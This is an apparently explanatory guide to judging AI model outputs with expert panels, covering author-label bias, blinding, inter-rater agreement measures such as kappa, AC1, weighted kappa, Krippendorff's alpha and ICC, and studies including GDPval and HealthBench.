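| Harasta and colleagues | Lawyers | Correctness of legal documents (1 to 5) | 4.55 | 4.24 |
| Harasta and colleagues | Law students | Correctness of legal documents (1 to 5) | 4.81 | 4.19 |
| *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* | Psychiatrists | Summaries for depression care | 3.48 | 3.07 |
| Ruben and colleagues | Lay people | Empathy of chatbot's answers (1 to 5) | 3.65 | 3.30 |
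| Ruben and colleagues | Lay people | Empathy of physicians' answers (1 to 5) | 2.58 | 2.33 |
| Festor and colleagues, second experiment | Lay people | Quality of relationship advice (1 to 5) | 3.91 | 3.60 |
| Todasco and Cesare | Lay people | Short stories (1 to 7) | 4.72 | 4.52 |

The penalty is usually a few tenths of a point, and the text itself can matter much more. In Ruben and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot's answers scored about a point higher than the physicians' under either label. The exact size of the label's effect there is uncertain because the researchers excluded some participants, including those who misremembered the supposed author. This left about twice as many people in the physician-label groups as in the chatbot-label groups, so the groups may no longer have been comparable.

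These results make it less likely that bias explains the AI's lead in the diabetes study. If the six clinicians had the usual bias, they would have given lower scores to answers they recognised as AI, and the true gap would be larger than 0.8 points. But a panel of six may not share that bias, since it could happen to consist mostly of enthusiasts or mostly of sceptics. Todasco and Cesare found that readers with a positive view of AI applied little or no penalty, while those with a negative view were less willing to recommend a story with an AI label.

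Automated graders need blinding too. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, asked 556 people and 13 models to compare a passage by the French writer Raymond Queneau, in translation, with one by GPT-4 and choose which better matched a literary style. Without author labels, the people chose the AI passage 55.3% of the time. That fell to 47.8% with correct labels and rose to 61.5% with reversed ones, a difference of 13.7 percentage points between the two labeled conditions. For the models, the difference was 34.3 points. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) describes a similar penalty when models review research papers. The models gave lower ratings when told that an AI was the author, but not when told that AI had helped with the writing, code or research.

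### Remedies and their costs

The hospital could start by matching the length of the answers. The diabetes study shows that suggesting a length is not enough, so the staff should give the colleagues and the model the same limit. But if the model normally writes 200 words and the limit is 80, it may leave out warning signs it would otherwise give patients. The review would then test answers that the hospital does not plan to use. The staff could score a second set of the model's answers at their normal length to see how much the limit affects the scores.

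Removing headings, bold type and bullet points is easy and seems to have helped in the Swedish study, but a numbered list may be the clearest way to explain how to take a medicine. Tone raises the same problem, because Ruben and colleagues found that lay readers gave higher empathy scores to chatbot answers with more reassurance and a less hurried, more collaborative tone. The features that reveal a chatbot may therefore help make its answers good, in which case removing them would remove some of the quality that the physicians are supposed to judge.

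A more thorough remedy is to have one editor or model rewrite every answer in the same style, as researchers did when comparing research ideas from people and a model. A rewrite can change the meaning, such as by turning "avoid ibuprofen" into "try to limit ibuprofen", so a physician outside the panel should compare each version with the original. Even a faithful rewrite makes scores for clarity or empathy useless, because the panel would be judging the rewriter's wording. The panel could score accuracy and completeness on the rewritten answers, and other physicians could score clarity on the originals.

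Festor and colleagues instead selected the 50 pieces of human advice and the 50 pieces of GPT-4 advice that earlier readers had rated most human in a large collection. The prompts had instructed GPT-4 to sound human. Even so, the selected GPT-4 texts had averaged 4.40 for humanness on a five-point scale, compared with 4.87 for the human texts. Selecting texts this way also makes the sample unrepresentative, so the hospital could not use it to estimate the quality of the model's typical answers.

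Whatever the staff change, they should record the physicians' guesses to check whether the blinding worked. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, as in the diabetes study, clinicians judged both the quality and the source of each text. But someone who has to guess the source of the first text will look for clues in all the others. It is better to collect every score first, then show the answers again and ask the physicians to guess each source, explain why and say how sure they are. Physicians may still attribute the answers they liked to a colleague, so the guesses cannot prove bias.

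The staff can then group the ratings by whether the reviewer guessed the source correctly, guessed wrong or was unsure, and compare the gap between human and AI scores in each group. If the AI answers lead by about the same amount in all three groups, reviewers recognizing the source probably does not explain the lead. The comparison is imperfect because the groups contain different answers. For example, an AI answer mistaken for a colleague's may be unusually short or blunt, and that alone may affect its score.

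Comparing physicians with each other avoids part of this problem. In the diabetes study, the clinician who guessed the source no better than chance scored answers from both sources. If that clinician scored the AI answers higher by as much as the others did, recognizing the source would be a less convincing explanation for the difference, although one person is very little evidence.

The hospital could also test its own panel with random labels after the main review. It would need many more scores than the review itself. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference between the two labels is:

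standard error = 0.9 × √(2 / number of scores under each label)

With 72 scores under each label, the standard error is 0.15. Each of the three physicians would have to score 48 new answers, and the test would still miss a true penalty of 0.3 points about half the time. The staff would also have to mislead their colleagues about who wrote some of the answers, and tell them the truth afterwards.

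## Which measures of agreement should be reported?

The hospital's physicians have now scored the answers, and the staff want to report how closely the physicians agreed. *Assumptions behind Intercoder Reliability Indices* (Zhao, Liu and Deng) analyses 22 ways to calculate this. The choice matters because *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) cites a study in which 20 such measures gave significantly different results on the same data. The right measure depends on whether the experts gave labels or scores, how many there were, and what the staff plan to do with the result.

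### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose the hospital extends its review to 100 answers, and physicians A and B label each one safe or unsafe to send. The simplest measure is the share of answers that get the same label from both:

percent agreement = answers with matching labels / all answers

Every review should report percent agreement because anyone can understand it. On a five-point scale, the staff can also report how often two scores were within one point of each other. The weakness of percent agreement is that some labels match by chance, and how many do depends on how often the experts use each label.

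*Measurement in Health and Disease* describes a panel that judged whether past caesarean sections had been appropriate. Pairs of panel members agreed in 60% to 82.5% of cases. Two people deciding at random would agree 50% of the time if each called half the operations appropriate, and 68% of the time if each called 80% appropriate (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The researchers did not report how often the panel chose "appropriate", so readers cannot tell whether 60% was better than chance.

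Cohen's kappa, from Jacob Cohen's *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* (1960), subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

To get the chance agreement, the staff multiply the share of answers that A calls safe by the share that B calls safe, do the same for "unsafe", and add the two products. Kappa is 1 when the experts always agree. It is 0 when they agree only as often as they would if each assigned labels at random, keeping their own rate of "safe" labels. Kappa suits two experts who sort outputs into categories with no order.

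### When nearly every answer is safe

Kappa can be low even when two experts rarely disagree. The table shows two possible sets of 100 answers.

| | Mostly safe answers | Half safe, half unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Both say safe | 90 | 46 |
| Both say unsafe | 1 | 45 |
| Only A says safe | 5 | 5 |
| Only B says safe | 4 | 4 |
| Percent agreement | 91% | 91% |
| Kappa | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| AC1 (explained below) | 0.90 | 0.82 |

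In the mostly safe set, A calls 95 answers safe and B calls 94 safe. The chance agreement is therefore 0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.896, which leaves little room for improvement:

kappa = (0.91 − 0.896) / (1 − 0.896) = 0.13

In the evenly divided set, chance agreement is only 50%, so the same 91% agreement gives a kappa of 0.82. Statisticians call this the prevalence problem or the kappa paradox. Prevalence is the share of outputs with a given label.

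*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) used two annotators to check a system for tracking AI harms, and kappa was exactly 0 on some samples because one annotator gave every item the same label. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for an item on which raters agreed in 13 of 14 cases. It also reports 0.00 for an item on which they agreed in all 14, which cannot be right. With perfect agreement, kappa is 1 if the raters used more than one label. If they used only one, the formula divides zero by zero and kappa is undefined, as *ragR* (2026) explains.

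Still, a low kappa can be a useful warning. In the mostly safe set, A and B called ten different answers unsafe between them, and they agreed on only one. The staff can show this directly by calculating agreement for a single label:

agreement on "unsafe" = 2 × both unsafe / (2 × both unsafe + disagreements) = 2 / (2 + 9) = 18%

The same calculation for "safe" gives 95%. If the hospital wants physicians to catch dangerous answers, the relevant figure is 18%, and reporting only the 91% would hide it.

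However, having so few unsafe answers also makes kappa imprecise. If A had agreed with the other physician that one more answer was unsafe, kappa would have risen from 0.13 to 0.29. The 95% confidence interval around 0.13 runs from about −0.18 to 0.45, compared with 0.71 to 0.93 in the evenly divided set. To find out whether the physicians can recognise unsafe answers, the staff need more unsafe answers in the set. They could add some deliberately, as long as they report that the set no longer resembles what the model normally writes.

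### The dispute over AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet thinks that kappa overestimates how often experts agree by chance. In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008), he assumes that an expert either knows the right label or guesses between two labels with equal probability. Two experts can then agree by chance only if at least one of them is guessing, and in that case they agree half the time.

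Nobody can see which labels are guesses, so Gwet estimates the amount of guessing from how evenly the labels are divided. An even division suggests a lot of guessing and a lopsided one suggests little. If *p* is the average share of answers that the two experts call safe, the estimate is 4*p*(1 − *p*), and half of that is the chance agreement:

chance agreement for AC1 = 2 × p × (1 − p)

Gwet puts this into the same formula as kappa and calls the result AC1. In the mostly safe set, *p* is 0.945 and the chance agreement is 0.104, so AC1 is (0.91 − 0.104) / (1 − 0.104) = 0.90. With more than two labels, the chance agreement is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over all the labels, divided by the number of labels minus one. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that this chance agreement cannot exceed 0.5.

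Gwet tested the measures on simulated raters who guessed 5% of the time, with 95% of the cases belonging in one category. On average, kappa was 32% to 39% below the true reliability, while AC1 was within 1% of it. AC1 became more popular after *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), which Gwet co-wrote, compared the two measures on diagnoses of personality disorder in 67 patients.

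Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that 2*p*(1 − *p*), which AC1 uses as the probability of chance agreement, is the probability that two independent raters with the same *p* will disagree. Chance agreement becomes more likely as labels become more lopsided, so the correction for it should become stricter, but AC1's correction becomes more lenient.

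Vach and Gerke give an extreme example. Suppose reviewers A and B each call ten of the 100 answers unsafe but never choose the same ones. They agree on 80 answers, the lowest number possible with ten unsafe labels each. Kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76. If the reviewers had picked their ten answers at random, AC1 would typically be about 0.78. Vach and Gerke also criticize Gwet's simulation because Gwet defined the true reliability using the same model of guessing from which AC1 is derived.

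Kappa's model of chance is also unrealistic. According to *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, the most popular chance-corrected measures assume that raters guess deliberately and as much as possible, whereas real raters guess reluctantly.

Much of the dispute is about what experts do when they are unsure. Gwet's model is reasonable if a physician who cannot decide is equally likely to write "safe" or "unsafe". But a physician who has just read 20 safe answers in a row may well write "safe" by default. If both physicians do this, they will agree on most answers without having judged them, and AC1 will count nearly all of that agreement as beyond chance. For a hospital concerned about rare dangerous answers, this is the bigger risk, so kappa and the agreement on "unsafe" are more informative.

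Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, take neither side. They point out that agreement on the absence of a fault can be meaningful, as when aircraft engineers go through a checklist of possible defects and leave nearly every box unticked, but only if the engineers considered every box. Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main measure before seeing the results, then reporting it with the percent agreement, the prevalence of each label and at least one alternative measure. Otherwise, a team that calculates a kappa of 0.13 and an AC1 of 0.90 will be tempted to publish only the AC1.

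### Weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Scores on a scale have an order, so some disagreements are worse than others. Suppose reviewer A scores four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5, and reviewer B, who is stricter, scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4. Their agreement ranges from worse than chance to perfect, depending on the measure.

| Measure | Result for the four answers |
|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% |
| Agreement within one point | 100% |
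| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 |
| Weighted kappa, linear | 0.33 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.71 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, interval | 0.71 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.77 |
| ICC, consistency | 1.00 |
| Correlation | 1.00 |

Cohen's kappa is negative because it treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, introduced a version that gives partial credit for near misses. One way to write it is:

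weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed penalty / average penalty expected by chance)

The penalty is the distance between the two scores with linear weights and the square of that distance with quadratic weights, so quadratic weights penalize a two-point difference four times as heavily as a one-point difference. Here the observed penalty is 1 with either weighting, because B is always one point lower. To get the penalty expected by chance, the staff pair each of A's four scores with each of B's. Over these 16 pairs, the average distance is 1.5 and the average squared distance is 3.5, so weighted kappa is 1 − 1/1.5 = 0.33 with linear weights and 1 − 1/3.5 = 0.71 with quadratic weights.

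A weighted kappa is ambiguous unless the report names the weights. Quadratic weights can also make frequent small disagreements look unimportant. On one dimension of the geospatial review, the raters disagreed more than on any other, but always by a single level, and the quadratic weighted kappa was still 0.91. Giving these disagreements so little weight is acceptable if one level makes little difference, but not if the hospital sends answers that score 4 and rejects those that score 3.

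Weighted kappa is designed for two experts using an ordered scale, and it has the same prevalence problem as ordinary kappa. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators rated information that a model had extracted from court judgments. The great majority of their ratings were the same score, so small changes could swing weighted kappa widely, even below zero. The paper relies instead on AC2, a weighted version of AC1 that is open to similar objections. On a different task, where the annotators' counts were well spread out, weighted kappa was 0.91 with linear weights and 0.85 with quadratic weights.

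Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of experts and allows missing scores. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The observed disagreement is the average penalty between scores that different experts gave to the same output. The expected disagreement is the average penalty between any two scores in the table, regardless of expert or output. An output with four scores produces more pairs than one with two, and the formula adjusts for this so that every score has equal weight. It excludes any output with only one score, because there is nothing to compare that score with.

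Krippendorff illustrates the calculation with four observers and 12 items, where seven of the 48 values are missing. Alpha is 0.743 if disagreements are penalized by treating the values as category names, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks, and 0.849 if they are treated as numbers with equal distances between them. The staff should state which penalty they used. For an accuracy scale, ranks are the more cautious choice, since the step from 1 to 2 may not mean the same as the step from 4 to 5.

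*Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) argues for alpha as the standard measure. Alpha is a good default when three or more experts have each scored only some of the outputs, but it does not solve the prevalence problem. For the 100 answers, most of which are safe, alpha is 0.14, almost the same as kappa.

### Why correlation is not enough

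A correlation measures how well a straight line predicts one expert's scores from another's. If expert A scores four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5, and expert B scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4, their scores correlate perfectly but never match. A hospital that sends every answer scoring at least 4 would send two of these answers using A's scores and only one using B's. Differences in how widely experts spread their scores don't lower the correlation either, so scores of 1, 3 and 5 correlate perfectly with scores of 2, 3 and 4.

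The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) can take severity into account. It has several forms, often named with the codes that Patrick Shrout and Joseph Fleiss introduced in 1979. The table shows the main forms, with *k* as the number of experts. The last column uses the variances from the hospital's original review with three physicians (output 0.6, severity 0.1 and remainder 0.3).

| Form | Formula | Hospital |
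|---|---|---|
| One expert, absolute agreement: ICC(2,1) | output / (output + severity + remainder) | 0.60 |
| One expert, consistency: ICC(3,1) | output / (output + remainder) | 0.67 |
| Average of *k* experts, absolute agreement: ICC(2,k) | output / (output + (severity + remainder) / *k*) | 0.82 |
| Average of *k* experts, consistency: ICC(3,k) | output / (output + remainder / *k*) | 0.86 |

For the four answers that A and B scored, the output variance is 1.67. The experts' averages are 3.5 and 2.5, so the severity variance is 0.5. The remainder is zero. The absolute-agreement ICC for one expert is therefore 1.67 / (1.67 + 0.5) = 0.77, and the consistency ICC is 1.

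Absolute agreement is the right form if the scores themselves matter, for example because the hospital sends only answers above a certain score. Consistency is enough if the staff only want to rank the answers and every physician scores all of them. If different physicians score different answers, differences in their severity also affect the ranking, so the staff need absolute agreement.

Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, suggest calculating both consistency and absolute agreement, along with a simpler form, ICC(1,1), which does not separate differences in severity from the rest of the error. The experts differ in severity if consistency is higher than absolute agreement, and do not differ noticeably if all three values are nearly equal. ICC(1,1) is also the usual choice when a different set of experts scores each output, as in *SUST Bangla Emotional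 Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)*, where no listener heard all of the recordings.

The choice between an ICC for one expert and an ICC for the panel's average can matter even more. In *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment*, 265 lay people rated the accuracy of six items. The ICC was 0.31 for one rater with absolute agreement and 0.99 for the average of all 265 with consistency. Both numbers are correct, but 0.99 is almost no guide to how far one person's rating can be trusted. An average-score ICC is appropriate when the conclusion rests on the panel's average, and the report must then give the number of experts beside it.

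Qin, Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing test–retest reliability of patient-reported outcome measures using intraclass correlation coefficients*, found no consensus on which formula for the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) to use, even for the narrower problem of whether patients answer a questionnaire the same way twice. If a report gives only "the ICC was 0.8", readers have to guess which formula was used.

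### When the outputs are too similar

Reliability falls when the outputs are of similar quality, and kappa and alpha usually fall with it. Take the earlier error variance of 0.49. If the staff leave out the best and the worst answers, the output variance might drop from 1 to 0.25, and this restricted range would lower reliability from 0.67 to about half that:

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.49) = 0.34

The standard error of measurement, which is the typical error of a score, stays at 0.7 points (the square root of 0.49) in both cases, so the staff should report it alongside the ICC.

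*Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (Hallmen and André, 2026) describes a likely example, though its experts rated people rather than model outputs. Medical students advised an actor playing a parent who was hesitant about vaccinating a baby. Four communication experts divided 53 of these conversations (the VACC data) among themselves and rated each student's overall performance from 1 to 5. To check their agreement, all four rated the same five conversations and two of them rated a sixth, which produced 31 pairs of ratings.

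The two ratings in a pair were identical 42% of the time and within one point of each other 94% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.24. Hallmen and André attribute the low alpha to the restricted range of the six conversations. Some evidence supports this. Other VACC conversations with two ratings gave ICCs of 0.77 to 0.85, and a separate set of parent–teacher conversations had an alpha of 0.52 with nearly the same raw agreement.

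But the 94% is not good evidence of agreement either. Most ratings in the project were 3 or 4. Two experts who each tossed a coin to choose between 3 and 4 would give identical ratings half the time and always be within one point of each other. Six conversations are too few to show whether the performances hardly differed or the experts could not tell them apart. The experts would have to rate a larger, more varied set of conversations together to find out.

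The hospital could face the same uncertainty with a strong model. If nearly all its answers deserve a 4 or a 5, alpha will probably be low and agreement within one point will be close to 100%, whether or not the physicians judge them well. Adding some answers with known faults would help to show whether alpha is low because the physicians judge poorly or because the answers are similar in quality.

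### Where the cut-offs come from

Many papers translate their result into a word such as "substantial" or "good". The table shows the most common cut-offs.

| Source | Measure | Cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Landis and Koch | Kappa | Almost perfect above 0.80; substantial from 0.61; moderate from 0.41; fair from 0.21; slight from 0; poor below 0 |
| Krippendorff | Alpha | 0.80 or more reliable; 0.67–0.80 tolerable |
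| Koo and Li | ICC | Below 0.5 poor; 0.5–0.75 moderate; 0.75–0.9 good; above 0.9 excellent |

Landis and Koch (1977) introduced their labels for kappa values in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* to discuss a single example. Two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, had each sorted the records of 149 patients from Winnipeg and 69 from New Orleans into four categories, from certain to doubtful multiple sclerosis. They chose the same category for 43% of the Winnipeg patients and 48% of the New Orleans patients. The kappa values are 0.21 and 0.30, both labelled "fair". Landis and Koch called their divisions "clearly arbitrary" but useful as benchmarks for discussing this example. *Whose Safety?* (2026) still uses the labels for the agreement between two models that classified research papers.

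Krippendorff's cut-offs come from content analysis, in which researchers sort texts such as news articles into categories. Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the 0.8 cut-off to a remark in his 1980 textbook that correlations between two variables "tend to be insignificant" when the reliability of the labels is below that level. The remark rests on the assumption that the disagreements are random.

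Reidsma and Carletta used simulated data to show why that assumption matters. They trained a classifier on labels with errors and compared its apparent accuracy with its real accuracy. When the errors were random, the classifier was better than it appeared. When the simulated coders overused one label, the classifier could look better than it was, in some cases even with a kappa above 0.8. Expert reviews have a similar weakness. If B takes a point off every answer that sounds like a chatbot, agreement may fall no more than it would through carelessness. But B's habit lowers only the model's average, while careless slips would affect both sources alike.

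Koo and Li's cut-offs are part of a guideline on choosing and reporting ICCs, which *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* summarises. Researchers sometimes misquote the cut-offs. The Bangla speech project, for example, credits Koo and Li with a scale on which anything from 0.75 counts as "excellent", but it calls its own ICC of 0.751 "good", which matches the real guideline.

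None of these cut-offs can be universal, because the same experts can get very different results with a different measure or different outputs. On Landis and Koch's scale, the physicians who labelled the 100 mostly safe answers would have "slight" agreement by kappa and "almost perfect" agreement by AC1. Vach and Gerke argue against applying these labels to AC1, as does *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*. A confidence interval can also span more than one label. In the evenly divided set, the kappa of 0.82 counts as "almost perfect", but its interval extends well into "substantial".

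The required level also depends on the decision, as *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* points out. If one physician's score decides whether a patient receives an answer, a reliability of 0.6 is probably too low. If the staff only want to know whether the model scores higher than the colleagues on average, 0.6 may be enough, because random errors in individual scores partly cancel out. The staff should therefore choose a minimum before the review and state which conclusions they could not draw if the reliability is lower.

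### What to report

A reader should be able to judge the agreement without relying on a label. The hospital's report should cover:

- The design. The staff should state who the experts were, how they trained, which scale they used and whether they scored alone. They should also say how they chose the outputs, since a deliberately varied set raises most of these measures.
- The overlap. This is the number of outputs that two or more experts scored, and how many scored each one. If three physicians divide 400 answers and all score the same 20, the agreement figure rests on those 20.
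- The statistic and its exact form. "Quadratic weighted kappa", "Krippendorff's alpha for ranks" and "ICC(2,1), absolute agreement, one expert" are complete descriptions. The staff should add the percent agreement and state whether they chose the main measure in advance.
- A confidence interval. *Whose Safety?* calculates its intervals with a bootstrap, which recalculates the measure on 2,000 random samples drawn from the study's own data. Such intervals usually reflect only the choice of outputs. Gwet (2008), in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters*, points out that they leave out the extra uncertainty from the choice of experts, so with three physicians the true uncertainty is larger.
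- Each dimension separately. In the diabetes study by Guo and colleagues, scores were far more reliable for empathy than for clinical accuracy, which a single overall figure would have hidden.
- The distribution of scores. The staff should show how often each expert gave each score. For two experts, a table that crosses A's scores with B's lets readers calculate any measure they prefer and see whether one expert is more severe.
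- Agreement before adjudication, the step in which experts settle on a final score. *Move Fast and Mend Things* reports it this way, although its annotators later resolved their disagreements by consensus.

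## How closely do experts agree about model outputs, and why do they differ?

Experts who judge model outputs sometimes agree almost perfectly and sometimes barely more than they would by chance. The studies use different measures and outputs, so their figures are hard to compare directly, and it is often more informative to look at what the experts disagreed about.

### Choosing between two pieces of work

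*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared seven models with human professionals on 220 tasks from 44 occupations. A task takes a professional nearly seven hours on average and may call for a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal document. Other professionals from the same occupation read the request and any reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled outputs. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and three experts graded each model output. Some outputs may have revealed their source, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

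A model's output scores 1 if the expert prefers it to the professional's, 0 if the expert prefers the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two experts who graded the same output, the formula is:

agreement = 1 − |first expert's score − second expert's score|

Agreement between two experts is scored as 1 if they made the same choice, 0.5 if only one called a tie, and 0 if they made opposite choices. The average was 70.8%, excluding 12 tasks that OpenAI's automated grader could not handle reliably.

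Some of this agreement would occur by chance. As an illustration, assume that the experts prefer the model's output 40% of the time, call a tie 10% of the time and prefer the professional's output 50% of the time. Two people choosing at random with these frequencies would make opposite choices 40% of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.5). Exactly one of them would call a tie 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). This gives:

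expected agreement = 1 − (0.40 × 1 + 0.18 × 0.5) = 0.51

corrected agreement = (0.708 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.40

The shares are assumed, so 0.40 is only a rough guide. They also differ between models, and Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement for the weakest models. They attribute this to weak outputs being easier to tell from a professional's work and less likely to win. But chance agreement is also higher for a weak model. If a model wins 12% of its comparisons, ties 4% and loses 84%, two graders choosing at random in those proportions would already reach 76% agreement. An observed agreement of 80% would then be only 0.17 after correcting for chance.

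The paper does not use the standard measures of agreement, Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa (a version for more than two raters) and Krippendorff's alpha. It calls them "less directly applicable" because the scores are ordinal, meaning that they have an order. This is true of the basic kappas, but weighted kappa and the ordinal form of alpha are designed for ordinal data. The paper's formula is identical to the observed agreement in linearly weighted kappa with three categories and lacks only the correction for chance.

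Other researchers have used these measures on similar judgments. *ChatGPT-Generated Advice on Sun Protection and Skin Cancer Prevention* used linearly weighted kappa for two dermatologists' scores of a chatbot's answers because the scale was ordinal. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) calculated an ordinal alpha for votes that, as in GDPval, could favor one output, favor the other, or declare a tie. The voters, a mix of experts and crowd workers, matched the majority vote 82.7% of the time, but alpha was only 0.478.

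In a follow-up in GDPval, OpenAI took GPT-5 outputs that had lost to a professional's work and showed them to other experts in the same occupation. The new experts judged the model's output better in 23% of ratings and bad or catastrophic in about 29%. Their most common verdict was that it was acceptable but weaker.

The experts probably disagreed partly because the question was broad, covering style, format and appearance as well as correctness. If one financial report has a messy layout and another has a small error in a formula, two accountants can notice both faults and still prefer different reports. A rubric that scores each dimension separately would show whether they disagreed about the faults or only about how much each one matters.

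### Physicians' yes/no judgments

Physicians make a narrower judgment in OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025. Each physician reads a health conversation and a model's response, then marks whether the response meets one written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. The judgments covered 29,511 cases, each pairing one response with one criterion, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them.

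The physicians agreed in 77.5% of cases, compared with 70.8% in GDPval, but they marked "met" 77% of the time, and two people choosing at random at that rate would agree in about 65% of cases. Corrected for chance, the physicians' agreement is roughly 0.36, so the simpler question did not clearly produce more agreement beyond chance.

Disagreement by theme ranged from 19.2%, for whether a response expressed an appropriate degree of uncertainty, to 30.0%, for whether it sought missing context. For emergency referrals it was 25.8%. HealthBench also measures agreement with macro F1, an accuracy score that gives the rarer label as much weight as the common one. Macro F1 between physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across themes. A coin toss would score about 0.46 on data with this share of "met" labels.

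Differences in how strict physicians are explain little of the disagreement. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4% of the variance in labels, and the criterion being judged accounted for 15.8%. Neither a physician's general strictness nor a criterion's general difficulty explained the remaining 81.8%. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven unusual physicians, overall disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

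### What the leftover 82% contains

The leftover 81.8% includes differences between the responses as well as disagreement between physicians, because Borgohain and Mariathas's statistical model has no term for the case itself. If two physicians both accept a good response and both reject a bad one, the difference between the responses adds to the leftover share, even though the physicians agree completely. Borgohain and Mariathas largely read the share as disagreement, attributing it to physicians' differing reactions to particular cases and to each physician's inconsistency from one occasion to the next.

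The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the leftover share is real. For labels scored 0 or 1, the variance that two physicians do not share is half their rate of disagreement:

unshared variance = 0.225 / 2 = 0.113

total variance = 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.177

The unshared part is therefore about 64% of the total and the shared part about 36%. Subtracting the published shares for physicians and criteria gives the last two rows of the table.

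| Source of the variance in labels | Share |
|---|---|
| Some criteria are easier to meet than others | 15.8% |
| Some physicians are stricter than others | 2.4% |
| Other differences between cases that physicians agree on | About 21% |
| Everything else | About 61% |

The estimate assumes two raters per case, which was true of 94.1% of cases. It suggests that about a quarter of the leftover share is real differences between cases. The other three quarters, about 61% of the total, is still the largest part and can't be divided further with these data. When two physicians disagree, there is no majority to show whose judgment is unusual. No physician judged the same case twice, so we can't distinguish a firm medical opinion from a moment's inattention.

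More raters for each case would show whether physicians were divided into two groups or one physician disagreed with the rest. Distinguishing differences of opinion from accidental errors would require the same physicians to judge the same cases more than once.

### Missing facts and borderline answers

The best clue to why experts disagree comes from labels that physicians attached to some of the HealthBench questions in a separate exercise. The labels distinguish reducible uncertainty, from causes such as missing context or an ambiguous phrase, from irreducible uncertainty, where medical knowledge is unsettled.

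| Type of question | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only irreducible uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Some reducible uncertainty | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Reducible uncertainty multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55 (95% confidence interval 2.13 to 3.06). Irreducible uncertainty made no detectable difference, with an odds ratio of 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25).

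Suppose a patient asks the hospital, "Can I take ibuprofen for a headache?" and doesn't mention any other medicines. The model says yes and gives the usual dose. Physician A pictures a healthy adult and calls the answer safe. Physician B considers patients who take warfarin and calls it unsafe. If the patient had mentioned taking warfarin, both physicians would have called the answer unsafe.

When the evidence for a treatment is mixed, two physicians who would choose differently for their own patients can still agree that a response should explain that the evidence is mixed. This may be why the irreducible cases caused no extra disagreement.

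Adding a rule to the rubric would be better than adding the missing facts to the hospital's questions, because real patients leave those facts out and a good answer may be one that asks for them. For example, the rule could require an answer about a painkiller to ask about other medicines or name the dangerous combinations. Such a rule would not settle most disagreements, because the type of uncertainty explained only about 3.4% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Some of that effect may also come from the criteria that physicians applied to these questions.

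Physicians also disagreed more about responses of middling quality. This is partly true by definition, because Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality by the share of "met" labels, and a response that divides physicians gets a middling share. When the researchers left out each case's own labels, quality still had an effect, but it explained only 3.0% of the variation.

Several other likely causes had little or no effect. No two of the 26 medical specialties differed reliably in their rates of disagreement. Physicians who judged cases in their own specialty agreed no more than others, although the researchers had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases they judged. Criteria that called for a value judgment produced slightly more disagreement than factual ones, but the type of criterion, its length and the length of the response together explained only 1.2% of the variation.

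### Rating scales for medical answers

*Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues, 2026) presents a rubric meant to suit many kinds of health output. A panel of 23 experts revised it over three rounds. The final version has ten dimensions, including accuracy, safety, empathy and referencing. Clinicians rate each on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or mark it "not applicable".

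Fifteen clinicians then used it to score 250 outputs: answers to health questions from Reddit, images and videos, answers to pharmacists' questions, and letters between doctors. Three or four clinicians scored each output without knowing which model had produced it. Two clinicians gave the same response only 30.8% to 53.4% of the time, depending on the kind of output.

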